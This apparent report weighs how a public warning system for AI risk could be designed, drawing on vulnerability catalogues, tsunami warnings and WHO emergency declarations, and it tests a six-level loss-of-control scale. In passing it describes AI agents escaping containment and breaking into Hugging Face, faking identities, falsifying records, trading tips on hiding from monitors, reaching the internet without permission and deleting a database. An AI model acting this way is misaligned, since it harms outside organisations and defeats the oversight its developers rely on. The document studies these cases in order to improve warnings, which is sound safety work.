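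One flaw can't show which system is better, so Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the exercise for 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025. They took each system's top 5% 30 days after publication, then checked which flaws CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days. CISA added only 40, or about one in 1,000. Of these, 16 were in EPSS's top 5%, 5 were in CVSS's, and 21 were in neither. Among flaws from early 2026, it was unclear which system did better, since CVSS's top 5% included 4 of 11 and EPSS's included 3.

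Fewer than 1% of the flaws that EPSS picked in this test later appeared in KEV, which seems inconsistent with the 47% in its developers' test. Most of the gap probably comes from what each test counted. Empirical Security recorded exploitation activity for about 12,000 flaws a month, including ones that attackers have used for years, while Martinuz and Ceravolo counted only new KEV listings. An AI monitor that publishes its precision would also have to state what it counts as a true alert.

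KEV also leaves out many exploited flaws. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) compares 1,513 flaws in KEV with 4,599 in a similar list from the security company VulnCheck. Part of the difference may be deliberate, because CISA lists a flaw only if there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. CISA also adds some flaws very late. In May 2026 it added a Windows flaw that the Conficker worm had used in 2008.

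### When the sorters and fixers fall behind

The people who sort flaws can be overwhelmed too. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the NVD, used to try to analyze every CVE entry and add details such as a severity score. It processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, a record, but in April 2026 it announced that it would do this only for entries that meet certain criteria. According to MeriTalk, it now gives priority to flaws in KEV. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," a NIST computer scientist said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

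AI is part of the reason more software flaws are being published. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws on its own. Epoch AI found that by July, 21 major software vendors and open-source projects were publishing about 2,500 high- or critical-severity flaws a month, five times the record before the announcement. It attributes some of the rise to AI and some to more people looking for flaws. Earlier growth had other causes. In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) put AI-discovered flaws at under 1% of the total and pointed to databases cataloging old flaws.

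The number of flaws that attackers are known to use has grown more slowly than the number of new CVE entries. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reported a forecast that the number of urgent flaws would stay flat. Both that forecast and the 66,000 figure proved too low. From August to late November, CISA added 152 flaws to KEV, about twice as many as in the same period of 2025, while new CVE entries roughly quadrupled. Someone who responded to every new entry would therefore handle about twice as many entries for each flaw added to KEV as a year earlier, although some of the autumn's flaws may still be added later.

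Fixing software flaws can also break systems. In October 2026, an alert about flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, led to urgent calls for updates. On November 17, a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to patching after the PHP alert and said some systems did "not come back up" as expected.

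Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages within the same few days. The government said it had no indication that the outages were connected or caused by attackers. The NSA outage is the only one with an official explanation that involves the rush to patch, but the NSA itself said only that the network had failed during routine maintenance.

That outage shows that C, the cost of responding to an alert, includes the risk that a hurried patch will take down the system it was supposed to protect, as well as staff time.

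Even before that outage, CISA had given agencies permission to wait. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer action on lower-risk ones. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency on four questions:

- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

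CISA answers the last three questions for every CVE entry, and the agency that runs the system answers the first. A public alert about an AI model could work similarly. The monitor would report what the model can do and whether it has done so outside a test, and each customer would check whether its own copy has access to anything important.

### Thirteen entries for one intrusion

AI incidents are much rarer than software flaws, but duplicate reports can make them look more common than they are. The OECD runs an automated monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. At least 13 of its entries mention the Hugging Face intrusion, and six are about that intrusion alone. The other seven combine it with related events, such as the takeover of the German wiki or an investigation by the state of Alabama.

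The entries also contradict one another. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13, while OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* dates it to July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reports breaches at other companies but adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. Language models wrote these summaries, and the OECD says it doesn't verify them independently.

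The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the duplicates arise. A news service first groups articles that seem to describe the same event, and language models decide whether the event is an incident, a hazard or neither. The system then compares its summary of the event with the ten most similar summaries on file, and another language model decides whether any match. The system adds new articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event." Newspapers covered the Hugging Face intrusion for months, well past the four-day limit.

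Anyone who used these entries to estimate a base rate would count one famous intrusion up to 13 times and an obscure one once, if at all. A subscriber notified of each entry would get alert fatigue from a single true event.

The AI Incident Database has human editors and keeps a single entry for the intrusion. That entry, *Incident 1604*, gathers 12 reports and an editor's dated notes on what emerged later. An entry like this is much easier to use, but it takes editorial work. The OECD estimates that its monitor adds about 30 entries a day, so it would pass 1,604 entries in less than two months.

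### Merging reports and limiting alerts

Merging all 13 entries into one record would fix the count, but some of them contained important news. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* reported a second victim, which gave other Modal Labs customers a reason to check their accounts. The news of Alabama's investigation didn't require any action from them. A monitor could keep one record for each event and send a new notice only when an update changes what someone should do.

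It should also avoid merging too much. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents both involved agents attacking real organizations during tests, and a single record for both could hide that two developers had made similar mistakes. Separate but linked records would keep that information.

A monitor could also set an alert budget, a cap on how many alerts it sends an audience in a given period. Martinuz and Ceravolo's 5% limit is one example. A budget makes the monitor rank its findings, so it can't call all of them urgent.

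In the same study, so many flaws had a CVSS score of exactly 9.8 that the score alone couldn't determine which ones fit within the budget. A tie-breaking rule that favored flaws published earlier decided 1,678 of the list's 1,919 places. An AI monitor that labeled its findings only "high" or "critical" would likewise have to choose almost arbitrarily among equally rated findings.

A fixed cap is also dangerous when several real emergencies happen close together. In July 2026, a monitor limited to one public alert a month might have used it when OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and had none left when Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30. The cap would work better as a default that the monitor can exceed if it publishes its reason. If ten monitors each issued one alert a month, the same readers would still receive 120 a year, so the monitors would need to share a cap or at least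 coordinate their alerts.

No one has measured how many AI alerts a security team or a member of the public can handle, so any initial limit would be a guess. A monitor could start with a low limit and track how many recipients open each alert and follow its recommendations.

Separate channels reduce the load further. Few people outside security teams read the CVE list or need to, because specialists and software sort it and everyone else gets the fixes as updates on their phones. An AI monitor could likewise put every documented indication in a searchable register for researchers, send technical notices to developers and cloud companies, and keep public alerts for cases where many people need to act. Specialists can also get alert fatigue, as the Washington dispatchers did, so the technical channel needs its own filter and someone responsible for responding.

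### Waiting for confirmed exploitation

A simple rule for AI, modeled on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, could be to issue a public alert when there is reliable evidence that a model has done something dangerous outside a test. CISA's rule doesn't require harm, since it counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones, but it doesn't count a researcher's demonstration that an attack would work.

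Under such a rule, Palisade's shutdown experiments would not lead to an alert, because they are demonstrations. The Hugging Face intrusion would, as would the UK AI Security Institute's incident, in which an agent tried and failed to slip malicious code into a real software project. False alarms would be rare, since the monitor would be reporting documented conduct. CISA's requirement of a clear remedy is also worth copying, because it would stop a monitor from alarming people who can't do anything about the threat.

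The main objection to waiting for confirmation is that it would come too late in a catastrophe. KEV works because attackers tend to use the same flaw against many victims, so an alert prompted by the first few attacks can help protect the remaining targets. If a model's first seriously harmful act were a very large disaster, an alert issued afterward might reach few people in time.

Software defenders can act before exploitation is confirmed because they have the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), but nobody could build a reliable equivalent for AI yet. EPSS learns from thousands of exploited flaws every month, while the record of AI agents attacking outsiders contains only a small number of incidents, several of which share a cause.

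A rule that requires confirmation can still produce early alerts if smaller incidents come before serious harm. One of OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and an alert at that point would have been both confirmed and early. This is a good argument for counting unauthorized access as confirmation, even when it does no damage. But if a dangerous model behaved well until it could do great damage, there would be no earlier incident to confirm. To cover that case, a monitor needs a second rule that allows alerts on indirect evidence.

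## Warning before the danger is confirmed: the case of tsunamis

Tsunami centers routinely issue alerts based on indirect evidence. They can measure an earthquake within minutes, but by the time they can measure the wave, it may be too late to evacuate. The earthquake is a proxy, a sign that monitors can observe quickly and that often, but not always, comes before the danger.

A tsunami starts when the seafloor moves and displaces the water above it. The waves can cross the deep ocean at 500 miles an hour, and the instruments that detect them are far apart. According to a review by the US National Academies, a tsunami can reach coasts near the earthquake that caused it before any instrument has recorded the waves.

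Scientists also know little about the earthquake in the first few minutes. Dave Snider of the US National Tsunami Warning Center says in *Anatomy of a tsunami warning* (Owen, 2025) that the center has to issue an alert within five minutes. Establishing the type of fault, which strongly affects the chance of a tsunami, can take 20 minutes. A very large earthquake may still be under way when the alert is due. The one that caused the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami lasted nearly ten minutes.

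### From magnitude to wave height

The United States has two tsunami warning centers. The National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska covers the mainland coasts, and the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu covers Hawaii and other Pacific islands. Both base their first alerts on the earthquake's magnitude and switch to wave height when they can.

*Tsunami fears trigger alert messages* (Dengler, 2025) gives the magnitude thresholds for tsunami warnings after earthquakes off Alaska and the West Coast. An earthquake of magnitude 7.1 or more triggers a warning for all coasts within 250 km. The warning zone doubles from magnitude 7.6 and extends more than 1,000 miles from 7.9. The first estimate of a large earthquake's magnitude can be wrong by a full unit or more.

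The National Weather Service's *Tsunami Warning Center Operations* (2022) sets alert thresholds for wave height, measured above normal sea level. A coast gets a warning if the forecast or observed height is over 1 meter, or if the expected impact is unknown. It gets an advisory if the forecast is between 0.3 and 1 meter. The center cancels the alert when heights are below 0.3 meters and falling in most of the places it monitors.

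The National Tsunami Warning Center's *Message Definitions* lists four kinds of message:

| Message | Threat | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Information statement | Minor waves at most | None |
| Watch | Not yet known | Stay alert for more information |
| Advisory | Strong currents likely | Stay away from the shore |
| Warning | Flooding possible | Evacuate |

Even the information statement is useful, because people who felt the shaking might otherwise evacuate unnecessarily. A watch and a first warning are usually both based on earthquake data alone. The watch goes to coasts far enough away that the center has time to check for a tsunami before one could arrive.

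The center checks for a tsunami using tide gauges on the coast and deep-ocean sensors. These sensors sit on the seafloor and measure the weight of the water above them, so they can detect a very small tsunami far from land. The National Tsunami Warning Center's *User's Guide for the Tsunami Warning System* (2015) lists about 700 tide gauges and 50 deep-ocean sensors, along with 650 seismic stations. Scientists use the readings to correct their forecasts. They normally issue a new message every 30 to 60 minutes, and each message gives the time until the next one.

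### Kamchatka, July 2025

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, the largest anywhere since 2011, struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. Hawaii had almost six hours before the first wave arrived. The timeline below combines the bulletins of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) with an account by its director, McCreery, in *PTWC Response as a US TWC*.

| Time in Hawaii | What happened | Alert for Hawaii |
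|---|---|---|
| 1:25 pm | The earthquake began | None |
| 1:33 pm | The center estimated a magnitude of 8.0 | Watch |
| 2:17 pm | The center raised its estimate to 8.7 | Watch |
| 2:43 pm | The center had a 0.9-meter reading from a deep-ocean sensor near Kamchatka | Warning |
| 7:10 pm | The first waves arrived | Warning |
| 8:09 pm | A gauge on Maui recorded 1.74 meters, the highest in the state | Warning |
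| 10:38 pm | Waves had fallen below the warning level | Advisory |
| 8:58 am, July 30 | Waves had fallen below the advisory level | Cancelled |

The center kept Hawaii under a watch for 70 minutes, even after raising its magnitude estimate, because it had time to wait for a sensor reading. When it issued the warning, residents still had almost four and a half hours to leave.

The waves on Maui were well above 1 meter, so the warning was correct by the center's own standard. An opinion piece in the Honolulu news outlet Civil Beat (2025) still complained that the warning had overstated the threat. A reader replied that bays and headlands can make a tsunami much higher on one beach than on another a few miles away, and that deep-ocean sensors can't show which beach will be hit. Emergency officials have struggled to decide whether to refine their warnings so that fewer people have to evacuate.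 But Civil Beat's *Tsunami prediction has gotten much better. Hawaiʻi just needs more data* (2025) notes that the current system is simple because residents find their house on a map and either stay or go. Redrawing the zones during an emergency could confuse them.

The National Tsunami Warning Center issued 35 bulletins in 39 hours for Alaska and the West Coast, and changed the alert level separately for different stretches of coast. For example, four hours after the earthquake, it raised the far north of California from an advisory to a warning. Waves there reached 1.18 meters at Crescent City and badly damaged a dock, but nobody was injured.

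### Northern California, December 2024

An earthquake struck off northern California at 10:44 am on December 5, 2024. The center estimated its magnitude at 7.3 and issued a warning at 10:49. It had no time to wait, because the first waves could have reached the town of Fort Bragg at 11:10.

At 11:24 the National Tsunami Warning Center lowered its magnitude estimate to 7.0, just under Dengler's threshold for issuing a warning, according to its bulletin archive, *WEAK53 PAAQ* (2024). But the center had no observations of the sea to report, and it kept the warning in place. At 11:46 a gauge north of San Francisco recorded a peak of 9 centimeters, and at 11:54 the center cancelled the warning. The fault turned out to be a type that rarely produces large tsunamis.

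NOAA's *Cape Mendocino, California Tsunami, December 5, 2024* reports that the warning covered about 500 miles of coast. Nearly 5 million people received it. Schools evacuated, and trains stopped running through the tunnel under San Francisco Bay. *Ready for the Big One?* (Dengler, 2024) describes traffic jams in Humboldt County, near the earthquake, so bad that ambulances would have struggled to get through. The phone system used for the warning could not send the cancellation.

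Afterward the National Weather Service explained that it has to issue a first warning before it can observe a wave. "If you evacuated, you did the right thing," it told residents, as quoted in FOX Weather's *Why Thursday's Tsunami Warning was issued* (2024). This is a fair defense of the warning's timing, but not of the area it covered. The 250 km rule would have taken the warning only as far south as Sonoma County. However, the center can start and end a warning only at preset points on the coast, so the warning had to include San Francisco Bay and continue to Santa Cruz County. States have complained about these points for more than a decade. Many people had a confusing morning because the map was outdated, and a better one would have made the false alarm much less disruptive without delaying the warning.

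### Hawaii's record of false alarms

In 1946 a tsunami from Alaska killed 158 people in Hawaii, which then had no warning system. The United States had one running by 1949. After the 2004 disaster, AP's *False Alarms Plague Pacific Tsunami System* gave an estimated false-alarm rate of 75%, so about one warning in four was followed by a damaging tsunami. Under the cost-loss rule, that rate can be acceptable for a danger this deadly.

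Needless evacuations are expensive, though. In May 1986 Hawaii's state government sent everyone home because of another Alaskan earthquake. The tsunami was harmless, but it arrived during a huge traffic jam on the coast, which a destructive wave would have turned into a disaster. A commonly cited estimate puts the day's lost pay and business at more than $30 million.

Deep-ocean sensors have since prevented some unnecessary evacuations. In November 2003, an early sensor showed that a tsunami from Alaska's Aleutian Islands was small, so Hawaii avoided an evacuation that would have cost an estimated $68 million. NOAA also credits better forecasts with avoiding false alarms during the 2009 Samoan tsunami. The National Academies found that adding sensors had improved the centers' ability to detect tsunamis and forecast their size.

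These examples don't give a new percentage to compare with the old 75%, and Hawaii has evacuated too few times for such a figure to mean much. The benefit also goes mostly to coasts far from the earthquake. On coasts close to it, as in California, sensors can shorten a false alarm but usually can't prevent it.

### Japan's warning that was too low

On March 11, 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency made the opposite mistake and underestimated an earthquake. According to its *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), the earthquake began at 2:46 pm, and three minutes later the agency issued a warning based on an estimated magnitude of 7.9. The actual magnitude was 9.0. The agency forecast waves of 6 meters in Miyagi Prefecture and 3 meters in Iwate and Fukushima.

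The agency's fast method measures only quick vibrations, with periods of up to about five seconds. Above magnitude 8, these vibrations hardly get stronger and the extra energy appears in slower waves, so the method can't tell a huge earthquake from a large one. A slower method should have corrected the estimate after 15 minutes, but the shaking was too strong for most of the instruments it relied on. Researchers had also expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area, so the wrong estimate seemed plausible.

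At about 3:10 pm a buoy 10 km offshore recorded a rapid rise in sea level. Four minutes later the agency raised its tsunami forecast to more than 10 meters for Miyagi and 6 meters for Iwate and Fukushima. At 3:30 it raised the forecasts again. About 20,000 people died or went missing.

The agency believes the low forecasts may have led some people to think the seawalls would protect them. It also announced the first small waves as it measured them, including one of 0.2 meters, and these announcements may have persuaded others to delay or stop evacuating. GFDRR, a disaster-reduction program at the World Bank, also concludes that the underestimate probably contributed to delays. Neither estimates how many lives a better forecast would have saved.

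In 2013 the agency changed its messages. If it suspects that it has underestimated an earthquake, it now assumes the largest one it considers possible in that area. The first warning then describes the expected wave as "Huge" or "High" and gives no height in meters. The agency adds the height about 15 minutes later, when it has better data. While a warning is in force and the measured waves are still small, it reports "Currently Observing" instead of their height.

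The Japanese agency starts with the worst case because a power failure might prevent people from receiving a corrected warning. This policy will probably cause more false alarms about huge waves. Like the agency, AI monitors could leave out numbers they don't trust, but they shouldn't copy its practice of withholding small readings. The agency announced that practice in advance and withholds the readings only during the emergency. A monitor that held back a reassuring test result for weeks would look dishonest when the result came out.

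### What AI monitors have and lack

With a physical model, tsunami scientists can calculate from the seafloor's movement roughly when a wave will reach Hawaii and how high it will be. Nobody can make a similar calculation when one AI agent leaves a note for others. AI monitors come closest in narrow cases. For example, if an agent has obtained a working password for a company's server, an engineer can list what the agent could reach. An indicator like that deserves more weight than a general sign such as lying in a test.

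The centers also have decades of records, yet most of the Pacific system's alarms were false. AI monitors have a far shorter record, so they should expect to do worse at first. A longer record wouldn't solve everything, though. In Japan, expectations based on past earthquakes helped hide the error in 2011, and AI monitors likewise shouldn't assume that the next incident will be about as bad as the last.

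Access to data may be an even bigger difference. Many separate agencies run seismic stations, and no one can keep a large earthquake secret. The earliest signs of trouble with an AI model are usually in the developer's logs. An outside monitor therefore couldn't have issued even a watch about the messages that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026.

People who get a tsunami warning know what to do, and they can usually go home within a day. Some responses to an AI alert are just as clear and easy to reverse, such as cutting off an agent's internet access or changing passwords. Asking customers to stop using a model altogether is more disruptive, and they may not know when they can use it again.

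Tsunami centers also learn quickly whether they were right. California's false alarm lasted 65 minutes. Some questions about AI can be answered quickly too. For example, Anthropic found its first three break-ins within about a day of starting to look. An early alert about AI should therefore address a question that people can settle by checking logs or repeating a test, such as whether agents have broken into other companies, rather than whether a model would eventually have caused a disaster.

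Despite these differences, an AI monitor can fix its threshold in advance. Scientists on duty at a tsunami center don't have to debate whether an alarm would be embarrassing, because they have already agreed on the magnitude that requires one. An AI monitor could likewise commit to issuing an alert whenever an AI agent gains unauthorized access to outside systems, whichever company built the agent. However, it shouldn't adopt the rule that an unknown impact calls for a full warning. The impact of concerning AI behavior is nearly always unknown, so almost every signal would lead to a full warning.

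The monitor can also make its first alert provisional. Hawaii at first got only a watch after the Kamchatka earthquake, while California got a warning after a much weaker earthquake, because the center had time to check the danger to Hawaii before a wave could arrive. The six weeks between an OpenAI agent first reaching the internet and the attack on Hugging Face would have been enough time for a watch asking developers and hosting companies to search their logs. But a tsunami center can calculate when a wave will arrive, and nobody in May could have known that the attack was six weeks away. An AI watch should therefore tell people to stay alert and also ask them to take easy precautions immediately, such as restricting agents' internet access.

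Finally, the monitor can announce when its next update is due. The Honolulu center promised Hawaii a new message at least every hour until the threat had passed. An AI monitor might promise an update every week and publish it even if the only news is that the developer still hasn't handed over its logs. Customers would then know the question was still open, and the developer would have a reason to answer it before the next update.

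## One declaration or graded levels: WHO emergencies and scales for AI

US tsunami centers choose among four kinds of message. Until 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) had only one formal alarm, the declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern." Groups that study AI risk have mostly proposed graded scales.

### How WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, a treaty among 196 countries, define an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers people in other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths.

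The process starts in the country where an outbreak occurs. A WHO brief lists four diseases that a country must report immediately, even if it has only a single case: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, influenza of a type new to humans, and SARS. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
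- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. WHO generally keeps these reports confidential while it checks them. If the country refuses WHO's help and the risk is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. Before countries amended the rules in 2024, WHO was permitted but not instructed to do this, as the marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows.

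WHO's director-general makes the final decision on whether to declare an emergency, after consulting the affected country. If the two agree that there is an emergency, a panel of outside experts called the Emergency Committee advises on how countries should respond. If the two can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether to declare an emergency. Its advice isn't binding. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox even though nine of the committee's 15 members opposed it.

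The regulations therefore have a low threshold for telling WHO and a higher one for telling the world. AI has no equivalent of the low threshold. In May 2026, no rule clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone outside the company that its agents were leaving each other messages.

### Three disputed decisions

In 2009 critics accused WHO of raising the alarm too early. It declared an emergency over a new H1N1 influenza virus in April, and in June it announced a pandemic, the top phase of a separate six-phase scale. The phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how sick it made people, and most patients recovered without treatment. Some governments bought far more vaccine than they needed, including France, which ordered 94 million doses and used less than a tenth.

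The BMJ, a medical journal, reported that some experts who had advised WHO on pandemics had financial ties to drug companies. An outside review led by the physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticized WHO for lacking a good measure of severity and for keeping the committee members' names secret during the emergency. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated the true number at around 280,000. The danger was real but much smaller than many people had imagined when they heard the word "pandemic."

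WHO was too late in declaring an emergency over Ebola in 2014. Laboratories identified the virus in Guinea in March, and by late June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO staff had discussed a declaration in June but worried that the affected countries might see it as a "hostile act." An independent panel later suggested an intermediate level of alert, which WHO could use earlier in a crisis.

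The COVID-19 dispute is about a one-week delay in declaring an emergency. The Emergency Committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split almost evenly, so Tedros waited. The committee complained about the "restrictive binary nature" of the decision and asked for an intermediate level. It met again on January 30, and Tedros declared an emergency that day, with still fewer than 100 known cases outside China.

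An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by January 22. It also found that most countries did little after the declaration, and it called February 2020 a "lost month." Many governments acted only after March 11, when Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the regulations. The week's delay in declaring an emergency mattered less than many governments' inaction over the next six weeks. Governments that ignored an emergency would probably have ignored an intermediate alert too.

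An intermediate level would have helped most in 2014, because WHO staff could have proposed it without accusing anyone of causing an international emergency. It would not have prevented the dispute in 2009, when WHO already had a graded scale but based it on how far the virus had spread rather than how severe the disease was.

### A new tier above the emergency

In June 2024 the treaty's members added a second level, the "pandemic emergency." An outbreak of a communicable disease qualifies if it is already an international emergency and meets four further conditions:

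- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what those countries' health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The new tier is meant to "trigger more effective international collaboration," according to PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas. Think Global Health connects it to the slow response to COVID-19. In effect, the tier gives legal meaning to "pandemic," the word that finally got governments to act in March 2020.

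The critics of 2014 and 2020 had asked instead for a level below the emergency. Negotiators considered an "early action alert" of that kind but left it out of the final text. WHO can now issue a higher-level alert when a disaster is under way, but it still has no formal way to warn that something might become an emergency.

The amendments took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025, the date given in WHO (2024). WHO declared no new emergency that year. It ended its second mpox emergency on September 5, after almost 13 months.

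### Ebola in 2026

On May 17, 2026, Tedros declared an emergency over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons one criterion at a time. Congo had 246 suspected cases, but laboratories had confirmed only eight. However, eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two travelers from Congo with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Uganda's capital. WHO inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than anyone had detected. It also said it didn't know how many people had the virus, and judged that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency.

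Tedros declared the emergency before the Emergency Committee met. WHO published the committee's formal recommendations on May 22 in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

The inference was right. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by November 17. A week later, cases had passed 12,000, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

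The label stayed the same throughout. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that in August the epidemic was still an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. One likely reason is that it had not spread widely within several countries. WHO noted that Uganda, for example, had found no new cases since July 16. In November Tedros renewed the emergency again. By then Congo had more than 1,400 times as many confirmed cases as in May, an increase the label did not reflect.

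This is the best argument for more levels, but along with the label, WHO published case counts every few weeks and revised its advice as the epidemic changed. In November, for instance, WHO called for faster vaccine trials and more work in the areas where infections were rising. A health ministry could follow that advice without knowing whether the epidemic would rate a 3 or a 4 on a graded scale.

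A declaration can also hurt the country it is meant to help. In May, WHO told governments not to close their borders or restrict trade, and said that such measures usually come from fear and "have no basis in science." WHO has to repeat this advice because governments often react to the word "emergency" rather than the recommendations. A public alert about an AI model could similarly lead customers to drop the model when the monitor had only asked them to change a setting.

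### A six-level scale for loss of control

The most detailed graded scale for AI comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank whose seven indicators appeared at the start of this report. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published it in February 2026. In the table, "production" means real use rather than testing.

| Level | Color and name | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, baseline | AI systems operate normally, with no indications in research, testing or production |
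| 1 | Green, low | Indications appear only in research or controlled evaluations; and/or indicators appear in adversarial tests or academic studies but not in real use |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | Several research findings point to the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in production; and/or the behaviors appear in deployment but remain sporadic |
| 3 | Orange, high | Several production incidents show a consistent pattern across different deployments or uses; two or more indicators occur together in the same system or context; and/or once-sporadic behaviors become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
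| 4 | Red, severe | Production incidents are widespread; three or more indicators converge in a single case; there is evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm has occurred; and/or systems can operate on their own outside intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Black, emergency | Control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale; and/or a system has successfully pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects that cascade across connected systems or critical infrastructure |

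IST's publications refer to five levels, but the numbers run from 0 to 5, which makes six. IST's August summary described "five warning levels, ranging from Level 0" to Level 5, so the count of five doesn't seem to come from excluding Level 0.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite several models for their scale, including the UK's terrorism threat levels and WHO's pandemic phases. WHO abandoned its six phases in 2013, after the H1N1 dispute.

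### Would another reader choose Level 2?

On August 6, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) used the scale to rate the Hugging Face breach, the first three Anthropic incidents and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places them together at Level 2 because the behavior had moved from tests into production and all the incidents involved the same indicator, unauthorized resource acquisition.

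A skeptical reader could argue for Level 1. These agents were all being evaluated, and some of the usual safeguards were off. None was a product working for a customer. IST counts the incidents as production because the agents reached real systems, such as Hugging Face's production database. That's sensible, but the criteria don't specify whether "production" means where the model runs or where it does damage.

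The case for Level 3 is stronger and rests on IST's own findings. IST identifies two indicators in the Hugging Face breach, unauthorized resource acquisition and goal misgeneralization. Two indicators in the same system is one of the criteria for Level 3. IST also finds a consistent pattern across the incidents, in which agents fixated on a task had a path to the internet and nobody was monitoring them in real time. This pattern nearly meets another Level 3 criterion.

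Someone could even defend Level 4. IST finds three indicators in the most serious AISI case (unauthorized resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and three indicators in a single case is a criterion for Level 4. The agent's fake identities might also count as strategic concealment. However, the first four criteria for Level 4 are separated by semicolons, without an "and" or an "or", so it is unclear whether a case must meet all of them. If one is enough, the AISI case was Level 4, but if all four are necessary, it wasn't, because such incidents were not widespread.

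Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classified the 2025 database deletion as deception, self-preservation and scheming. If any one of the four conditions is enough for Level 4, the world had already reached that level when they published the scale, so they probably meant to require all four.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with one of the authors, offers a simpler test for the step from Level 3 to Level 4: whether people can still reverse the situation. The AISI incident falls below Level 4 by that test, since staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The test is clearer than the list of criteria, but the three-indicator criterion gives a different answer for this incident.

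Level 3's published wording fits the incidents best. Level 2 may still be a reasonable overall judgment, because the incidents were rare and, as IST points out, the agents seemed to be trying to finish a task, not pursue a broader goal. But the criteria don't exclude rare incidents or narrow goals from Level 3. IST also made its rating before the public learned that agents had falsified records and used a German wiki to trade tips on hiding from monitors. That evidence of concealment and coordination strengthens the case for Level 3.

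A monitor could find these problems before using such a scale by asking several outsiders to rate the same ten past incidents separately. It could then rewrite any criterion on which they disagreed. If experts who have read the same reports can't agree on a level, the public has little reason to trust a change in level.

### Measuring consequences or test scores instead

Apollo Research sorts events by their consequences. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then defined three categories:

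- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can contain it.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data in a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. Eight of their 12 scenarios involve bounded loss of control, and four involve strict loss of control.

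They place each scenario on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. Both scores come from the same formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Damage of $1.4 billion gives a score of 62, and damage of $550 trillion, which Stix and colleagues use as the top of the scale, gives 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, an incident that cost $10 million would still score about 47. They use the same dollar estimate for both axes, so readers can't use the graph to tell a severe event that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can stop. They acknowledge that severity and persistence aren't always equivalent.

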